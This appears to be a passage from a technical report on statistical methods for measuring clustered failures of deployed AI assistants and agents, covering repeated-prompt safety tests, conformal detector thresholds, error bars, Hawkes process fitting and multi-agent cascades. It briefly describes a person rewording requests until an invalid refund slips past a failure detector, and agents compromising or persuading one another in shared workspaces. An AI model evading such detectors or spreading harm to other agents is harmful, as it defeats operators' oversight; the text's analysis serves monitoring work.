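Some safety tests avoid the complications of live use by sending a model the same prompt repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models with 90 prompts on safety and security. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, a setting that keeps random variation between answers low. Another language model labelled the answers. Under the broadest definition of failure, which includes nonsense and answers that avoid a clear refusal, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 7.8%. They had scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in a conventional test with three answers per prompt.

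Broadwater attributes this contrast to the number of answers. A larger sample is more likely to reveal rare failures. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three trials, but only a 13% chance of passing 100. However, more answers make an average more precise without changing its expected value. Under the paper's scoring rules, Gemma's labels from the longer test imply a score of about 0.88 rather than 0.978. The two tests probably differed in something besides the number of answers.

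The method treats every answer as an independent trial. Broadwater presents this as an approximation and warns that the error bars will be too narrow if answers are correlated, for instance because of temporary server faults. To forecast failures in use, the paper multiplies the failure probability by the number of requests. This forecast of the average requires the failure probability in use to match the one in the test, but it does not require independence, because expected numbers add up whether or not the failures are related. The two probabilities may differ in a system with memory, where earlier errors change the probability of failure. Broadwater excludes agent memory, drift and correlated failures from the method's scope.

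Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate how many answers it takes to get the first unsafe one. Their method allows the answers to one prompt to depend on each other in any way. If the answers were independent, the estimate would follow from the failure probability. For example, a prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer would need 100 answers on average.

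The method first trains a model to predict the waiting time, meaning the number of answers generated until the first unsafe one, from the prompt alone. It then generates answers to a separate set of prompts, up to a limit for each, and records when the first unsafe answer appeared, if one did. For some prompts the limit is too low to test the prediction, so the method gives extra weight to the prompts that do test it. Finally, it adjusts the predictions until an estimated 10% of prompts produce an unsafe answer sooner than predicted. Each adjusted prediction is a lower bound on the waiting time, and these bounds should hold for about 90% of new prompts.

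In the main experiment, a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, generated about 30 million completions of sentences from a collection of 99,442, and a classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. The limits held for close to 90% of prompts regardless of how many answers the researchers could generate, whereas the unadjusted predictions were too cautious. The guarantee applies to prompts on average, so an operator who selected the prompts with the highest limits could not assume that 90% of those limits would hold.

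The method needs the prompts to be independent draws from the same population as future ones, and the researchers must fix the limit for each prompt without regard to the answers. The answers in the test may depend on each other, but they must do so in the same way as in use, which matters for a system like B. One hundred fresh answers to "Can I return my kettle?" can therefore show how often B gets its opening reply wrong, but not how long B will go without an error in a conversation where each reply becomes part of the next input.

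For that, the operator would have to test whole conversations in which customers, or realistic simulations of them, react to B's replies. *Time-To-Inconsistency* comes closer to this by analyzing the time to failure in multi-turn conversations, using 36,951 turns from nine models. But if B also searches summaries of earlier cases, whole conversations are no longer independent, and testing them separately cannot measure errors that pass between them.

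### Guarantees that depend on the order of the data

Davidov and colleagues' method is a version of conformal prediction, which ranks past cases to give a guarantee about the next one. B's operator could use the basic version to set a failure detector's threshold. Suppose reviewers have found 99 wrong answers, and the detector has given each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The operator then flags every reply that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of the 99.

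If the next wrong answer is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, it is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. It scores below the threshold in only ten of those places, so the detector has at least a 90% chance of catching it. This holds for any detector, although a bad one will also flag many correct replies.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If the same badly written instruction caused all 100 wrong answers, they would be related, but their order might still not matter. Xie argues that exchangeability is still hard to justify for a deployed language model, because earlier answers and updates affect later ones. B's detector would catch fewer than 90% of the errors in a burst if, like Chakrabarti's, it were worse at catching the later errors in a series and the 99 examples were mostly isolated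 errors.

Adaptive prompts cause a further problem. Suppose someone wants B to approve an invalid refund and rewords the request each time the detector blocks B's reply. Even if each wrong reply independently had only a 10% chance of escaping detection, there would be a 90% chance that at least one escaped in 22 attempts. In practice, the person would also learn which wordings work, so later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

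Xie points to several repairs. Online conformal methods change the threshold as results arrive. B's operator might lower the threshold by 0.09 after every missed failure and raise it by 0.01 after every detected one. After T failures, of which M were missed, the threshold has risen by

0.01(T − M) − 0.09M = 0.01T − 0.1M.

The threshold cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the detector flags everything when the threshold is below 0, which makes it rise, and flags nothing when it is above 1, which makes it fall. Its net change is therefore at most 1.1, so the miss rate M/T is within 11/T of 10%. After a typical month of 900 failures, the miss rate is between about 9% and 11%, regardless of the order of the failures or how customers adapted.

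This guarantee is strong for the average but weak for any particular day. A detector could miss the first ten failures in every burst, catch the next 90, and still meet the guarantee exactly. The operator also has to discover the missed failures soon enough to adjust the threshold, which is difficult for the reasons given in the previous section.

Weighted conformal methods suit a change in the mix of cases. In the week after Christmas, for example, B's refund questions tripled while its other traffic stayed the same. If B's error rate on each kind of question stayed the same, an old refund error should count three times as much as any other when the operator sets the threshold. With the right weights, the 90% guarantee holds for the new mix. It no longer holds if B begins to make different mistakes on the same questions, or if attackers invent requests unlike any in the old data. Xie suggests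 that after such a change, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and build a new one from recent cases.

### Error bars for clustered failures

An operator who only wants an accurate error bar on B's failure rate has simpler options. One is to use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow any dependence within a group, such as a conversation, but assume that the groups are independent. For each group, the operator adds up the differences between each outcome and the overall average, then squares the sum. To get the standard error, the operator adds these squares across groups, takes the square root, and divides by the number of outcomes.

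Suppose B sends 6,000 replies in a day, six in each of 1,000 conversations, and 30 are wrong. The failure rate is 0.5%. If the failures fall in 30 different conversations, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points, the same as for independent replies. If they fall in ten conversations, three in each, the standard error rises to 0.16 points and the 95% interval widens from 0.32–0.68% to 0.19–0.81%.

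The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to Anthropic models on reading tests with several questions about each passage. On DROP, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gives, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, it was 1.10 times as large.

If a bad instruction affects 40 conversations in one afternoon, those conversations are not independent, and grouping replies by conversation will leave the error bar too narrow. The operator could group by day instead, but would then have few groups. For the ten daily counts, the Poisson formula gives a 95% interval of 27 to 33 failures for the mean. Treating each day as one observation, with the usual small-sample correction, gives 19 to 41. Even this may be too narrow because the counts are so skewed. *Don't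 Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and the operator has at most ten independent ones.

The block bootstrap avoids choosing groups in advance. The operator cuts the log into blocks of consecutive hours, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill a month, and repeats this many times. The spread of the simulated monthly totals estimates the uncertainty. Each block keeps the clustering inside it but loses any connection to its neighbors, so the blocks must be longer than a typical burst. For B, with enough data, different lengths would give these results:

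| Block length | Estimated standard deviation of the monthly total |
|---|---|
| None (Poisson formula) | 30 |
| 1 hour | 49 |
| 6 hours | 68 |
| 1 day | 73 |
| True value | 75 |

One-day blocks work well for B because its bursts fade within hours. Week-long blocks would be slightly better in theory, but a month contains only four of them. The method fails if B was updated during the month, because it mixes blocks from before and after the update as if either could occur at any time. It also cannot produce a burst worse than the worst one on record.

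For a statistic without a convenient formula, such as the stickiness ratio, the operator can draw whole sessions with replacement and recalculate the statistic each time. Broadwater similarly drew whole prompts rather than single answers when comparing temperatures. This preserves everything that happens within a session but breaks any connection between sessions. If a few customers account for most conversations, the operator should draw customers instead of sessions. If wrong summaries pass from one customer to another, the operator should draw periods long enough to contain the whole spread. In OpenAI's tests of July 2026, about 1,200 agents used one message board, which makes them a single group, so resampling them could not show how often such an attack would happen again.

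## Fitting a self-exciting model

The checks so far can show an operator that failures cluster more than traffic explains. They give only a rough idea of how many further failures each failure triggers, and they don't show how quickly those follow. Fitting a Hawkes process to the log estimates both. Assistant B's parameters were given earlier (μ = 0.5, α = 1.2 and β = 2 an hour, so n = 0.6), but a real operator has to estimate them from the failure times.

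### Scoring a set of parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well a set of parameters accounts for the failures in a window from 0 to T:

ℓ = Σ log λ(t_i) − ∫λ(t)dt, with t running from 0 to T.

The formula comes from dividing the window into slices so short that none holds two failures. A slice of length Δ contains a failure with probability about λΔ and no failure with probability about exp(−λΔ). Multiplying the probabilities of all the slices and taking the logarithm gives the formula, apart from a term in Δ that is the same for every model. The sum is larger when the intensity is high at the moments when failures happened. The integral adds up the number of failures expected in each slice under the model, given the failures before it. Subtracting it lowers the score of a model whose intensity is high all the time.

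Suppose B fails at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 6.0 and 6.1 hours in an eight-hour window, with no failures shortly before it.

| Failure at | Intensity just before | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 1.2 | 1.304 | 0.266 |
| 1.5 | 1.600 | 0.470 |
| 6.0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 6.1 | 1.483 | 0.394 |

The logarithms sum to −0.256. The baseline contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the integral, and each failure contributes nearly 0.6. The last two contribute slightly less because part of their effect falls after the window ends. The integral is 6.976, so the log-likelihood is −0.256 − 6.976 = −7.23.

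The best constant rate for the same data is 5/8 = 0.625 failures an hour, which has a log-likelihood of 5·log(0.625) − 5 = −7.35. The Hawkes process with B's parameters has a log-likelihood 0.12 higher, so it makes the five failure times about 1.13 times as probable as the constant rate does. That is almost no evidence of self-excitation, even though the failures look clustered.

The constant rate also had an advantage in this comparison, because only its model was fitted to these five failures. If the operator fits the Hawkes parameters too, the best score is about −6.40, with μ = 0.36, n = 0.42 and β = 4.7. That is 0.95 better than the constant rate, but it takes two more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, deducts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, so the constant rate still ranks higher, though five failures are too few to settle which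 model is better.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because measuring time in minutes instead of hours would lower both scores by 5·log(60), or about 20.5.

### Which failure triggered which

If the model is right, the same numbers give the probability that one failure triggered another. Just before the failure at 1.2 hours, the intensity was 1.304 failures per hour, of which 0.5 came from the baseline and 0.804 from the failure at 1.0 hours. The probability that the earlier failure triggered the later one is therefore 0.804/1.304, or about 0.62.

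The failure at 1.5 has a 0.31 probability of coming from the baseline, a 0.41 probability of being triggered by the failure at 1.2, and a 0.28 probability of being triggered by the one at 1.0. The probability that an earlier failure triggered the one at 6.1 is 0.66, while for the one at 6.0 it is less than 0.001. Adding the trigger probabilities for all five failures gives the model's expected number of triggered failures, which is about two.

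These probabilities hold only if B's parameters are right. The constant-rate model fits these data almost as well, and under that model they are all zero.

### Finding the best parameters

The direct way to fit the model is to adjust μ, α and β with a numerical optimizer until the log-likelihood stops rising. This often works, but the peak can be hard to locate. For example, B's mean rate of 1.25 failures an hour is consistent with both μ = 0.5, n = 0.6 and μ = 0.6, n = 0.52, and only the finer timing of the failures distinguishes the two. *Scaling Hawkes Processes* (Ko, Zhang and Holbrook, 2026) reviews fitting methods and cites earlier work on earthquakes by Veen and Schoenberg, who found that the likelihood can be so flat around its peak that standard optimizers fail to converge.

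Veen and Schoenberg instead used expectation-maximization (EM), which treats each failure's parent as missing data. EM alternates between an expectation step, which calculates the parent probabilities under the current parameters, as above, and a maximization step, which re-estimates the parameters by treating those probabilities as fractional counts of failures.

With B's parameters as the starting point, 3.03 of the five failures are attributed to the baseline over eight hours, so the new μ is 0.38. The five failures have 1.97 offspring between them, so the new n is about 0.40. The average delay between parent and offspring, weighted by the probabilities, is about 14 minutes, so the new β is about 4.3 an hour. Repeating the two steps leads to the best fit given above.

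EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local peak, so the operator should run it from several starting values. It also gives no error bars by itself. Ko and colleagues point to Bayesian sampling, which draws many plausible sets of parameters instead of finding one best set. A simpler option is to simulate many logs from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and see how much the estimates vary.

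Computing time matters for large logs. In principle, the intensity at each failure depends on every earlier failure, so a month of 900 failures involves 404,550 pairs. With an exponential kernel, the running update described earlier, a shortcut known since 1979, avoids almost all of this work. Let R_i be the sum of exp(−β(t_i − t_j)) over all failures j before failure i. Then R_1 = 0 and

R_i = exp(−β(t_i − t_(i−1)))·(1 + R_(i−1)).

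The intensity at failure i is μ + αR_i, so 899 short updates replace the 404,550 pairs. For the failure at 1.5 hours, R is exp(−0.6)·(1 + 0.670) = 0.917, which gives the 1.600 in the table.

The shortcut does not help EM in its usual form, since EM needs a probability for every pair. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for simulated errors in a self-driving car's perception system, where a bad camera image can cause a missed object and then a wrong position. Its method cuts the record into pieces and considers only parents in the same piece as the error. This is much faster, but it misses every parent whose offspring falls in a later piece, so the estimated triggering is too weak if the pieces are short. For B, hour-long pieces would separate 43% of parents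 from their direct offspring, and day-long pieces about 2%.

### Choosing a kernel

The exponential kernel assumes that the effect of a failure fades at a constant rate. But the effects of B's failures might fade at two different rates, since an error in a conversation matters for a few minutes, while a wrong summary can mislead customers for days. A single exponential would have to use one rate for both.

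A sum of exponentials can approximate kernels of other shapes, as in *Multivariate Hawkes Processes for Large-scale Inference* (2016). Each exponential needs its own recursive sum, as *Exponential Kernels with Latency in Hawkes Processes* (2021) sets out, so the computation still grows only in proportion to the number of failures.

The operator can also fix the decay rates in advance and estimate only the weights. Yan and colleagues did this for coding agents, with timescales of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 minutes. If all the weights must be zero or more, the likelihood has no local peaks lower than its highest one. However, the timescales limit what the model can detect, and a model whose longest timescale is 3.2 minutes will pick up little effect from a failure an hour earlier.

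Power-law kernels fade quickly at first and then very slowly. Suppose B's kernel were proportional to 1/(1 + ωs)² at s hours after a failure, with ω chosen so that half of the direct offspring still arrived within 21 minutes. About 6.5% would then arrive more than five hours later, compared with 0.005% under the exponential kernel. An operator who closed every incident after five quiet hours would regularly close incidents too early under the power law, but almost never under the exponential kernel. Ko and colleagues know of no recursion that makes power laws as fast to compute as exponentials.

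Neural versions replace the fixed formula with a neural network that calculates the intensity from the sequence of past failures. They can learn that two different failures together raise the intensity by more than the sum of their separate effects, which the standard model cannot express. Ko and colleagues expect neural versions to dominate forecasting, but note that they do not provide well-defined parameters or rigorous error bars. Such a model has no parameter n, and a typical failure log is far too small to train one.

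### Traffic and time of day

A constant baseline would make the extra failures on B's busy afternoons look like triggering. The simplest fix is to make the baseline proportional to the number of replies. B averages 250 replies an hour, so a baseline of 0.5 failures an hour is 0.2% of replies. The baseline is 1.2 failures in an hour with 600 replies and 0.08 in an hour with 40. The log-likelihood remains easy to calculate, because the baseline's part of the integral is 0.002 times the number of replies in the window.

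The risk per reply may also vary, for instance if evening customers ask harder questions. The operator can multiply the baseline by a separate factor for each hour of the day, or by a smooth daily curve with only two parameters. Yan and colleagues let the baseline for each repository depend on the session's age and on which model the agent used. If the baseline leaves out a slow change, the fit can still overstate triggering, as the next section explains.

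The triggered part may depend on traffic too. A wrong summary in B's memory does no harm until a customer asks a related question, which happens fifteen times as often at 600 replies an hour as at 40. If failures spread this way, the operator should fit the model on the request clock, so that both parts scale with use.

### Steps instead of hours

Agent logs often give the order of steps but no reliable times. In the discrete version of the model, each step has a failure probability that depends on a decaying sum of past failures. Let Y_k be 1 if step k fails and 0 otherwise. The memory F starts at 0 and follows

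F_(k+1) = r·F_k + Y_k,

where r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the memory that survives each step. The probability of failure at step k is

p_k = 1 − exp(−E_k·(b + q·F_k)),

where b is the baseline, q is the effect of a recent failure, and E_k is the exposure, such as the number of tool calls in the step. The exponential keeps the probability below 1.

With b = 0.03, q = 0.3, r = 0.5 and one tool call per step, an agent with no past failures has a 3% chance of failing at each step. After its first failure, that chance rises to 28%. If the next steps succeed, it falls to 16% and then to 10%. If the agent instead fails again on the next step, the memory is 1.5 and the chance rises to 38%. One failure adds 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + … = 0.6 to the later risk, so it directly triggers slightly fewer than 0.6 failures on average.

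The log-likelihood adds log(p_k) for every step that failed and log(1 − p_k) for every step that did not. Yan and colleagues used this form, with three memories of different lengths, for benchmark runs without a timestamp for each step. Steps they could not score still counted as steps, so the memories kept fading.

### Failures that lower the risk

A failure can also make the next one less likely. After an agent makes a mistake, a person may start to check its work, or an operator may pause it. A negative α can represent this effect, but the intensity cannot be negative, so the formula needs a floor at zero.

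If B's α were −1.2 instead of 1.2, a failure at the baseline would take the formula from 0.5 to −0.7. The actual intensity would be zero for 26 minutes, until the formula was positive again, and would then climb back towards 0.5. The integral must leave out those 26 minutes, so the software has to find when the intensity restarts after each failure. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Hawkes Processes with self-excitation or inhibition* (2021) does this for an exponential kernel, and the amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the number of failures. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) extends the method to several types of event.

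Yan and colleagues also allow negative weights but set the floor at the baseline intensity. Past failures can cancel one another's effects but cannot push the intensity below that baseline. The model suits an agent whose risk rises a few steps after an error instead of at once, but it cannot describe one that becomes safer than usual after a failure.

### Several agents or kinds of failure

Suppose B passes approved refunds to a second agent, R, which makes the payments. B's mistakes can cause mistakes at R, and R's error messages can confuse B. The branching ratio then becomes a table, or matrix, Γ. Each entry is the average number of failures of one kind that a single failure of another kind directly triggers:

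| | Triggered by one failure at B | Triggered by one failure at R |
|---|---|---|
| Further failures at B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Further failures at R | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If each agent starts with one failure, the next generation has on average 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 failures at B and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 at R. The generation after that has 0.64 at each. This mix of failures keeps its proportions from one generation to the next, so it is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which it shrinks each generation, 0.8, is its eigenvalue. The other eigenvalue is 0.2. The largest eigenvalue determines the long-run behavior, as n does for a single agent. If it is below 1, every cascade dies out.

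Looking at the agents separately can miss instability in the system as a whole. If R's effect on B rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the largest eigenvalue would be exactly 1, and three failures at B and two at R would produce, on average, another three and two, indefinitely. Each agent would still be stable on its own, and no entry in the table would exceed 0.6.

The mean rates also depend on the whole matrix. If λ̄ is the list of mean rates and μ the list of baselines, then λ̄ = μ + Γλ̄, which gives

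λ̄ = (I − Γ)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix. With the original table and baselines of 0.5 an hour at B and 0.1 at R, B averages 2.0 failures an hour and R 1.5. Unconnected, they would average 1.25 and 0.17. Nearly all of R's failures therefore originate in its connection to B, although R's own log would show only an unreliable payment agent. Preventing one baseline failure at B would avoid 6.25 failures in total across the two agents, against 3.75 for one at R.

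Some model structures rule out runaway cascades. Pan and colleagues assume that errors in a car's perception system pass only from one stage to the next, from sensors to object detection to localization. Because no error can return to an earlier stage, every cascade ends after the last stage and all the eigenvalues are zero. Adding a path back, for example by using the position estimate to aim the camera, would remove that guarantee.

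### A model of whole fleets

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, presents the fullest model of this kind for AI agents. It describes a fleet of agents that share a foundation model. The model separates shocks that hit every agent at once from failures that spread between agents, and it represents the spread as a Hawkes process with a branching matrix. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the average failure rate settles at a finite level only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1.

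In the simplest fleet model, each failure triggers η others on average, spread evenly over all K agents, so each entry in the matrix is η/K and the largest eigenvalue is η. Dividing the fleet into m equal, isolated groups reduces the largest eigenvalue to η/m. A fleet with η = 1.5 is unstable, but if it were split into two isolated halves, each half would have a largest eigenvalue of 0.75.

This result assumes that cutting a link eliminates the messages it carried. If each agent instead sent the same number of messages to the fewer agents it could still reach, the entries within each group would rise and η would stay at 1.5. Whether agents redirect their messages this way is an empirical question.

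Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish two ways for a harmful action to spread. An agent may be compromised through a technical link, such as a shared tool or password, or another agent may persuade it to act with its own permissions. Suppose an affected agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical links and persuades 0.4 more. Harm that spread by only one of these routes would die out. If every affected agent can spread harm by both routes, the combined ratio is 1.2, and in a large fleet an outbreak that takes hold eventually reaches about 31% of the agents. But if persuaded agents can spread harm only by persuasion, the same two measurements give a largest eigenvalue of 0.8, and the outbreak dies out.

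Nagaraj and Lee argue that the more dangerous assumption usually holds in a shared workspace, where a harmful action often means writing something that other agents read. This is plausible, but they have no fleet data to test it. All of their numbers are illustrative, and they call calibration the central open problem and the branching matrix its hardest part. Their simulations confirm the algebra but don't show how real agents behave. Even in the simulations, the estimated failure rate varied so much at a ratio of 0.95 that they left that case out of their accuracy figure. An operator can use the model to decide which links to measure, but not to estimate how close a fleet is to the limit.

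### Checking the fit

Every fitting method returns parameters, even when the model doesn't suit the data. A standard check of fit is time rescaling, which replaces the time between consecutive failures with the number of failures expected in that interval under the model, calculated by integrating the fitted intensity. If the model is correct, these rescaled gaps are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, however clustered the original failures were.

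For the five failures and B's parameters, the rescaled gaps are 0.50, 0.30, 0.60, 3.40 and 0.16, counting the first from the start of the window. The fourth covers the quiet period from 1.5 to 6.0 hours, when no failures occurred but 3.4 were expected under the model. An exponential gap is at least that long about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five gaps is that long is about 16%, so the fourth gap is not a reason to reject the model.

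The check is much stronger with a month of failures. If the model fits, about 37% of the rescaled gaps should exceed 1 and 5% should exceed 3. Runs of short gaps suggest clustering that the model doesn't capture, such as a second effect of past failures that fades more slowly. A formal test against the exponential distribution will be too lenient if the operator used the same failures to fit the parameters. A fairer test compares the result with those from logs simulated from the fitted model, each refitted and checked in the same way.

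Another check is to score the model on failures not used to fit it. Yan and colleagues held out the latest 40% of coding tasks in each repository. They kept the parameters fixed but updated the memory of past failures during each held-out session. For comparison, they fitted a Poisson model with the same information about each session but no memory of failures. This makes it a fair test of whether the memory helps, since with a weaker comparison, differences between repositories or models could be mistaken for an effect of memory.

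Sessions without failures affect this score because the integral lowers it when a model predicts many follow-up failures that don't occur. Yan and colleagues also split the score into one part for when the next failure occurs and one for its type, because a model could predict types well and still be useless for timing an alarm.

Ko and colleagues argue that forecasting accuracy is the only relevant way to compare models on large sets of events. They fitted a Hawkes process to 412,376 incidents of gun violence in the United States and estimated that each incident triggered 1.15 more on average, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 1.16 and a mean delay of almost a year and a half. They call the narrow intervals "particularly distressing" and write that they cannot fully trust the estimate without having compared other models. The interval is calculated on the assumption that the model is right,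 so it doesn't account for error from using the wrong model.

### How a fit goes wrong

**Rounded timestamps.** The model assumes that no two failures happen at the same instant. If the log records only whole minutes, two failures in the same minute have a gap of zero. Software that treats one as the other's parent can raise the likelihood without limit by increasing β, until the fitted memory is a fraction of a second. The operator can spread such failures at random within their minute and repeat the fit several times, or count failures per minute and use the discrete version of the model. Yan and colleagues did not adjust their whole-second timestamps, which is probably harmless because the shortest memory in their model is 48 seconds.

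The likelihood must include the probability of seeing no failures between the last one and the end of the observation window, as the derivation in *Make Hawkes Processes Explainable by Decomposing Self-Triggering Kernels* (2017) shows. Many formulas, including one in Ko and colleagues' review, end the window at the last failure instead. For the five failures, that would discard the quiet period from 6.1 to 8 hours and increase the advantage of B's parameters over the best constant rate from 0.12 to 0.78.

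**The start of the window.** Failures just before the log begins can trigger failures inside it, and a fit that ignores the earlier failures attributes the later ones to the baseline. At B, the excess intensity at a random moment averages 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 an hour, which leads directly to an average of 0.375 later failures. This hardly matters over a month but is nearly 4% of the failures in an eight-hour log. *Testing the causality of Hawkes processes with time reversal* (2017) corrects for it by adding the average excess at the start and letting it fade. New agent sessions usually need no correction if they begin without a history.

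**A small number of failures gives an imprecise estimate of n.** Even if the log recorded which failures were triggered, the standard error of n would be about √(n/N) for N failures. With n = 0.6, that is 0.11 for 50 failures and 0.03 for 900. Real logs do not record this, so the true uncertainty is larger. An operator with 50 failures might just be able to tell that n is above zero, but not whether it is 0.4 or 0.8, a difference that triples the mean cluster size.

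The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of agents and failure types. Ten agents have a matrix with 100 entries, so a month of 900 failures provides nine for each. Yan and colleagues had only 109 failures to fit 80 memory weights, which covered two failure types, four timescales and five repositories. They therefore added a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero unless the data clearly support them. One repository had no training examples of one failure type, so they could not estimate what triggers that type there. With so little data, combining similar agents and fitting a single n usually works better than estimating every link.

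## Telling triggering from a shared cause

Suppose assistant B's operator fits a Hawkes process to a month of failures, estimates n = 0.6 and finds nothing wrong with the rescaled gaps. If failures trigger one another, preventing one baseline failure avoids 2.5 failures on average. If a stale search index or a few difficult customers produced the clusters, preventing one failure avoids only that one. The model can fit equally well in both cases, because the likelihood measures how well past failures predict later ones, whatever the reason.

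### Two explanations for the same counts

Statisticians first met this problem in data on disease and factory accidents. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) reports accident counts for 584 workers who made high-explosive shells. Of these, 397 had no accident, 133 had one, 47 had two and seven had more. The dispersion ratio was 1.27, and a Poisson distribution did not fit.

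Greenwood and Yule described two possible reasons why some workers have more accidents than others. An accident might change a worker's later risk, or workers might differ in risk from the start. They expected both to play a part. A formula in which one accident made another more likely fitted the shell workers' accident counts well, but Greenwood and Yule refused to treat the fit as support for the formula's assumptions. One assumption, that each accident also made every other worker safer, was absurd.

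Triggering and a shared cause can produce the same distribution of failure counts. Suppose two fleets of 1,000 agents run for a day. In the first, each agent has a constant failure rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one failure a day. In the second, every agent starts at 0.693 failures a day (the natural logarithm of 2), and each failure permanently adds 0.693 to that agent's rate. In both fleets, about 500 agents have no failures, 250 have one, 125 have two, and the number of agents keeps halving with each additional failure.

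This pattern is a special case of the negative binomial distribution. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, describe the general version of the first fleet, where rates follow a gamma distribution. Rockhold and Kilpatrick also derive the negative binomial for the second fleet, where each event raises the risk by a fixed amount.

The times of the failures distinguish these two fleets. The first averages 0.5 failures per agent in each half of the day, while the second averages 0.41 in the first half and 0.59 in the second. But there is a third possibility, called a Pólya process, in which past failures matter less the longer an agent has run. Suppose an agent with x failures after t days has a failure rate of

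(1 + x)/(1 + t).

An observer of the first fleet who knew only an agent's failure record would estimate its failure rate with exactly this formula. The two fleets therefore match in the timing of failures as well as in the counts, and no record of failure times, however long, can distinguish them. Preventing an agent's first failure would distinguish them, because it would lower the agent's later risk in the Pólya fleet but not in the first fleet.

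*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gave economists their terms for the two explanations. True state dependence means that an event changes the chance of later events, while spurious state dependence means that past events only reveal a difference that was already there. Heckman credits the seminal work to Feller in 1943 and to Bates and Neyman, who showed that separating the two explanations requires individual histories. Earlier researchers had tried and failed to do it with counts alone.

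Heckman illustrates the possibilities with people drawing balls from urns, where red means the event happens and black means it doesn't. People may have urns with different mixtures. Or all urns may start alike, with each red draw adding more red balls, which is triggering. In a third version, someone replaces a random part of each urn after every draw, whatever its color. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, although no draw affects another. Similarly, when a search index goes stale for an hour, the failures it causes predict later failures less well as time passes, just as they would under a Hawkes kernel.

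Heckman studied the employment histories of married women. Among those past their childbearing years, earlier work made current work more likely, even after he adjusted for differences between women. Estimates that adjusted poorly for those differences greatly overstated the effect. The differences also changed over the years, so it would not have been enough to give each woman a fixed baseline likelihood of working.

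### A rate change that looks like triggering

Suppose that no failure at assistant A triggers another. Failures follow a Poisson process at 1.07 an hour, except that the rate triples for the same two hours every day, perhaps while the price index is rebuilding. The total is still 30 failures a day. An analyst who doesn't know about the two hours fits a Hawkes process with a constant baseline to a long record of these failures.

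The result is easy to calculate if the analyst fits by least squares, though a likelihood fit would give somewhat different numbers. At each moment, the analyst computes a smoothed recent failure rate, in which a failure s hours ago has weight β·exp(−βs). The estimate of n is the slope of the line that best predicts the current rate from this smoothed one:

n = G / (G + λ̄β/2).

G is the part of the smoothed rate's variance that comes from real changes in the failure rate. The other term, in which λ̄ is the mean rate, is the part that comes from chance. The fit is best when β is about 1.5 per hour. At that value, G is 0.23 and the chance part is 0.94, so n is 0.20. The analyst would conclude that earlier failures triggered a fifth of all failures, although they triggered none.

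The error grows with traffic. With the same daily tripling, the estimate is 0.64 at 300 failures a day and 0.89 at 3,000. When failures are frequent, a recent count closely predicts the current rate, and the model can fit this pattern only as strong triggering.

Daily totals would reveal the mistake in this case. Their dispersion ratio would be 1, because every day contains the same two hours, whereas real triggering with n = 0.64 would raise it to about 7. This check would fail if the rate tripled only on some days, because daily totals would then vary too.

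Financial researchers have debated this effect at length. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud concluded that markets operate close to n = 1, the critical value above which cascades grow. They reasoned that the rate of price changes stays correlated over very long periods, and that a stationary Hawkes process with such correlations must have n = 1. This is true of a Hawkes process, but long correlations also arise when trading is busier in some weeks than in others.

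Filimonov and Sornette had earlier estimated n at 0.7 to 0.8 for S&P 500 futures. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), they tested the higher estimate by simulating an independent Poisson stream for every trading day from 1998 to 2012, using that day's real average rate. The true n was zero, but Hawkes processes fitted to two months at a time gave values around 1. After they removed the shortened trading days, the estimates still exceeded 0.8.

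Real triggering combined with a changing baseline gave similar errors. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated series, each with n = 0.5, the fitted n was 0.9 if their baselines differed by 40% and 1 if they differed by 60%. Residual checks on the rescaled gaps could not reject the wrong models, so an operator cannot rely on them to find this mistake.

Hardiman and Bouchaud responded with the estimate described earlier, which uses the mean and variance of counts. It doesn't require choosing a kernel, a step Filimonov and Sornette had also objected to, but a changing baseline distorts it too, as in the month with the new model version. The 2015 review *Hawkes processes in finance* treats both the best estimator and the true behavior of n as matters of debate.

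One remedy is to let the baseline rate change over time. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) estimates a flexible baseline from the data and applies it to Japanese stock-index futures. But the operator has to decide how flexible the baseline may be. If it is too stiff, changes in the background rate get counted as triggering. A baseline flexible enough to follow every rise and fall also absorbs the triggered failures, which pushes the estimate of n towards zero.

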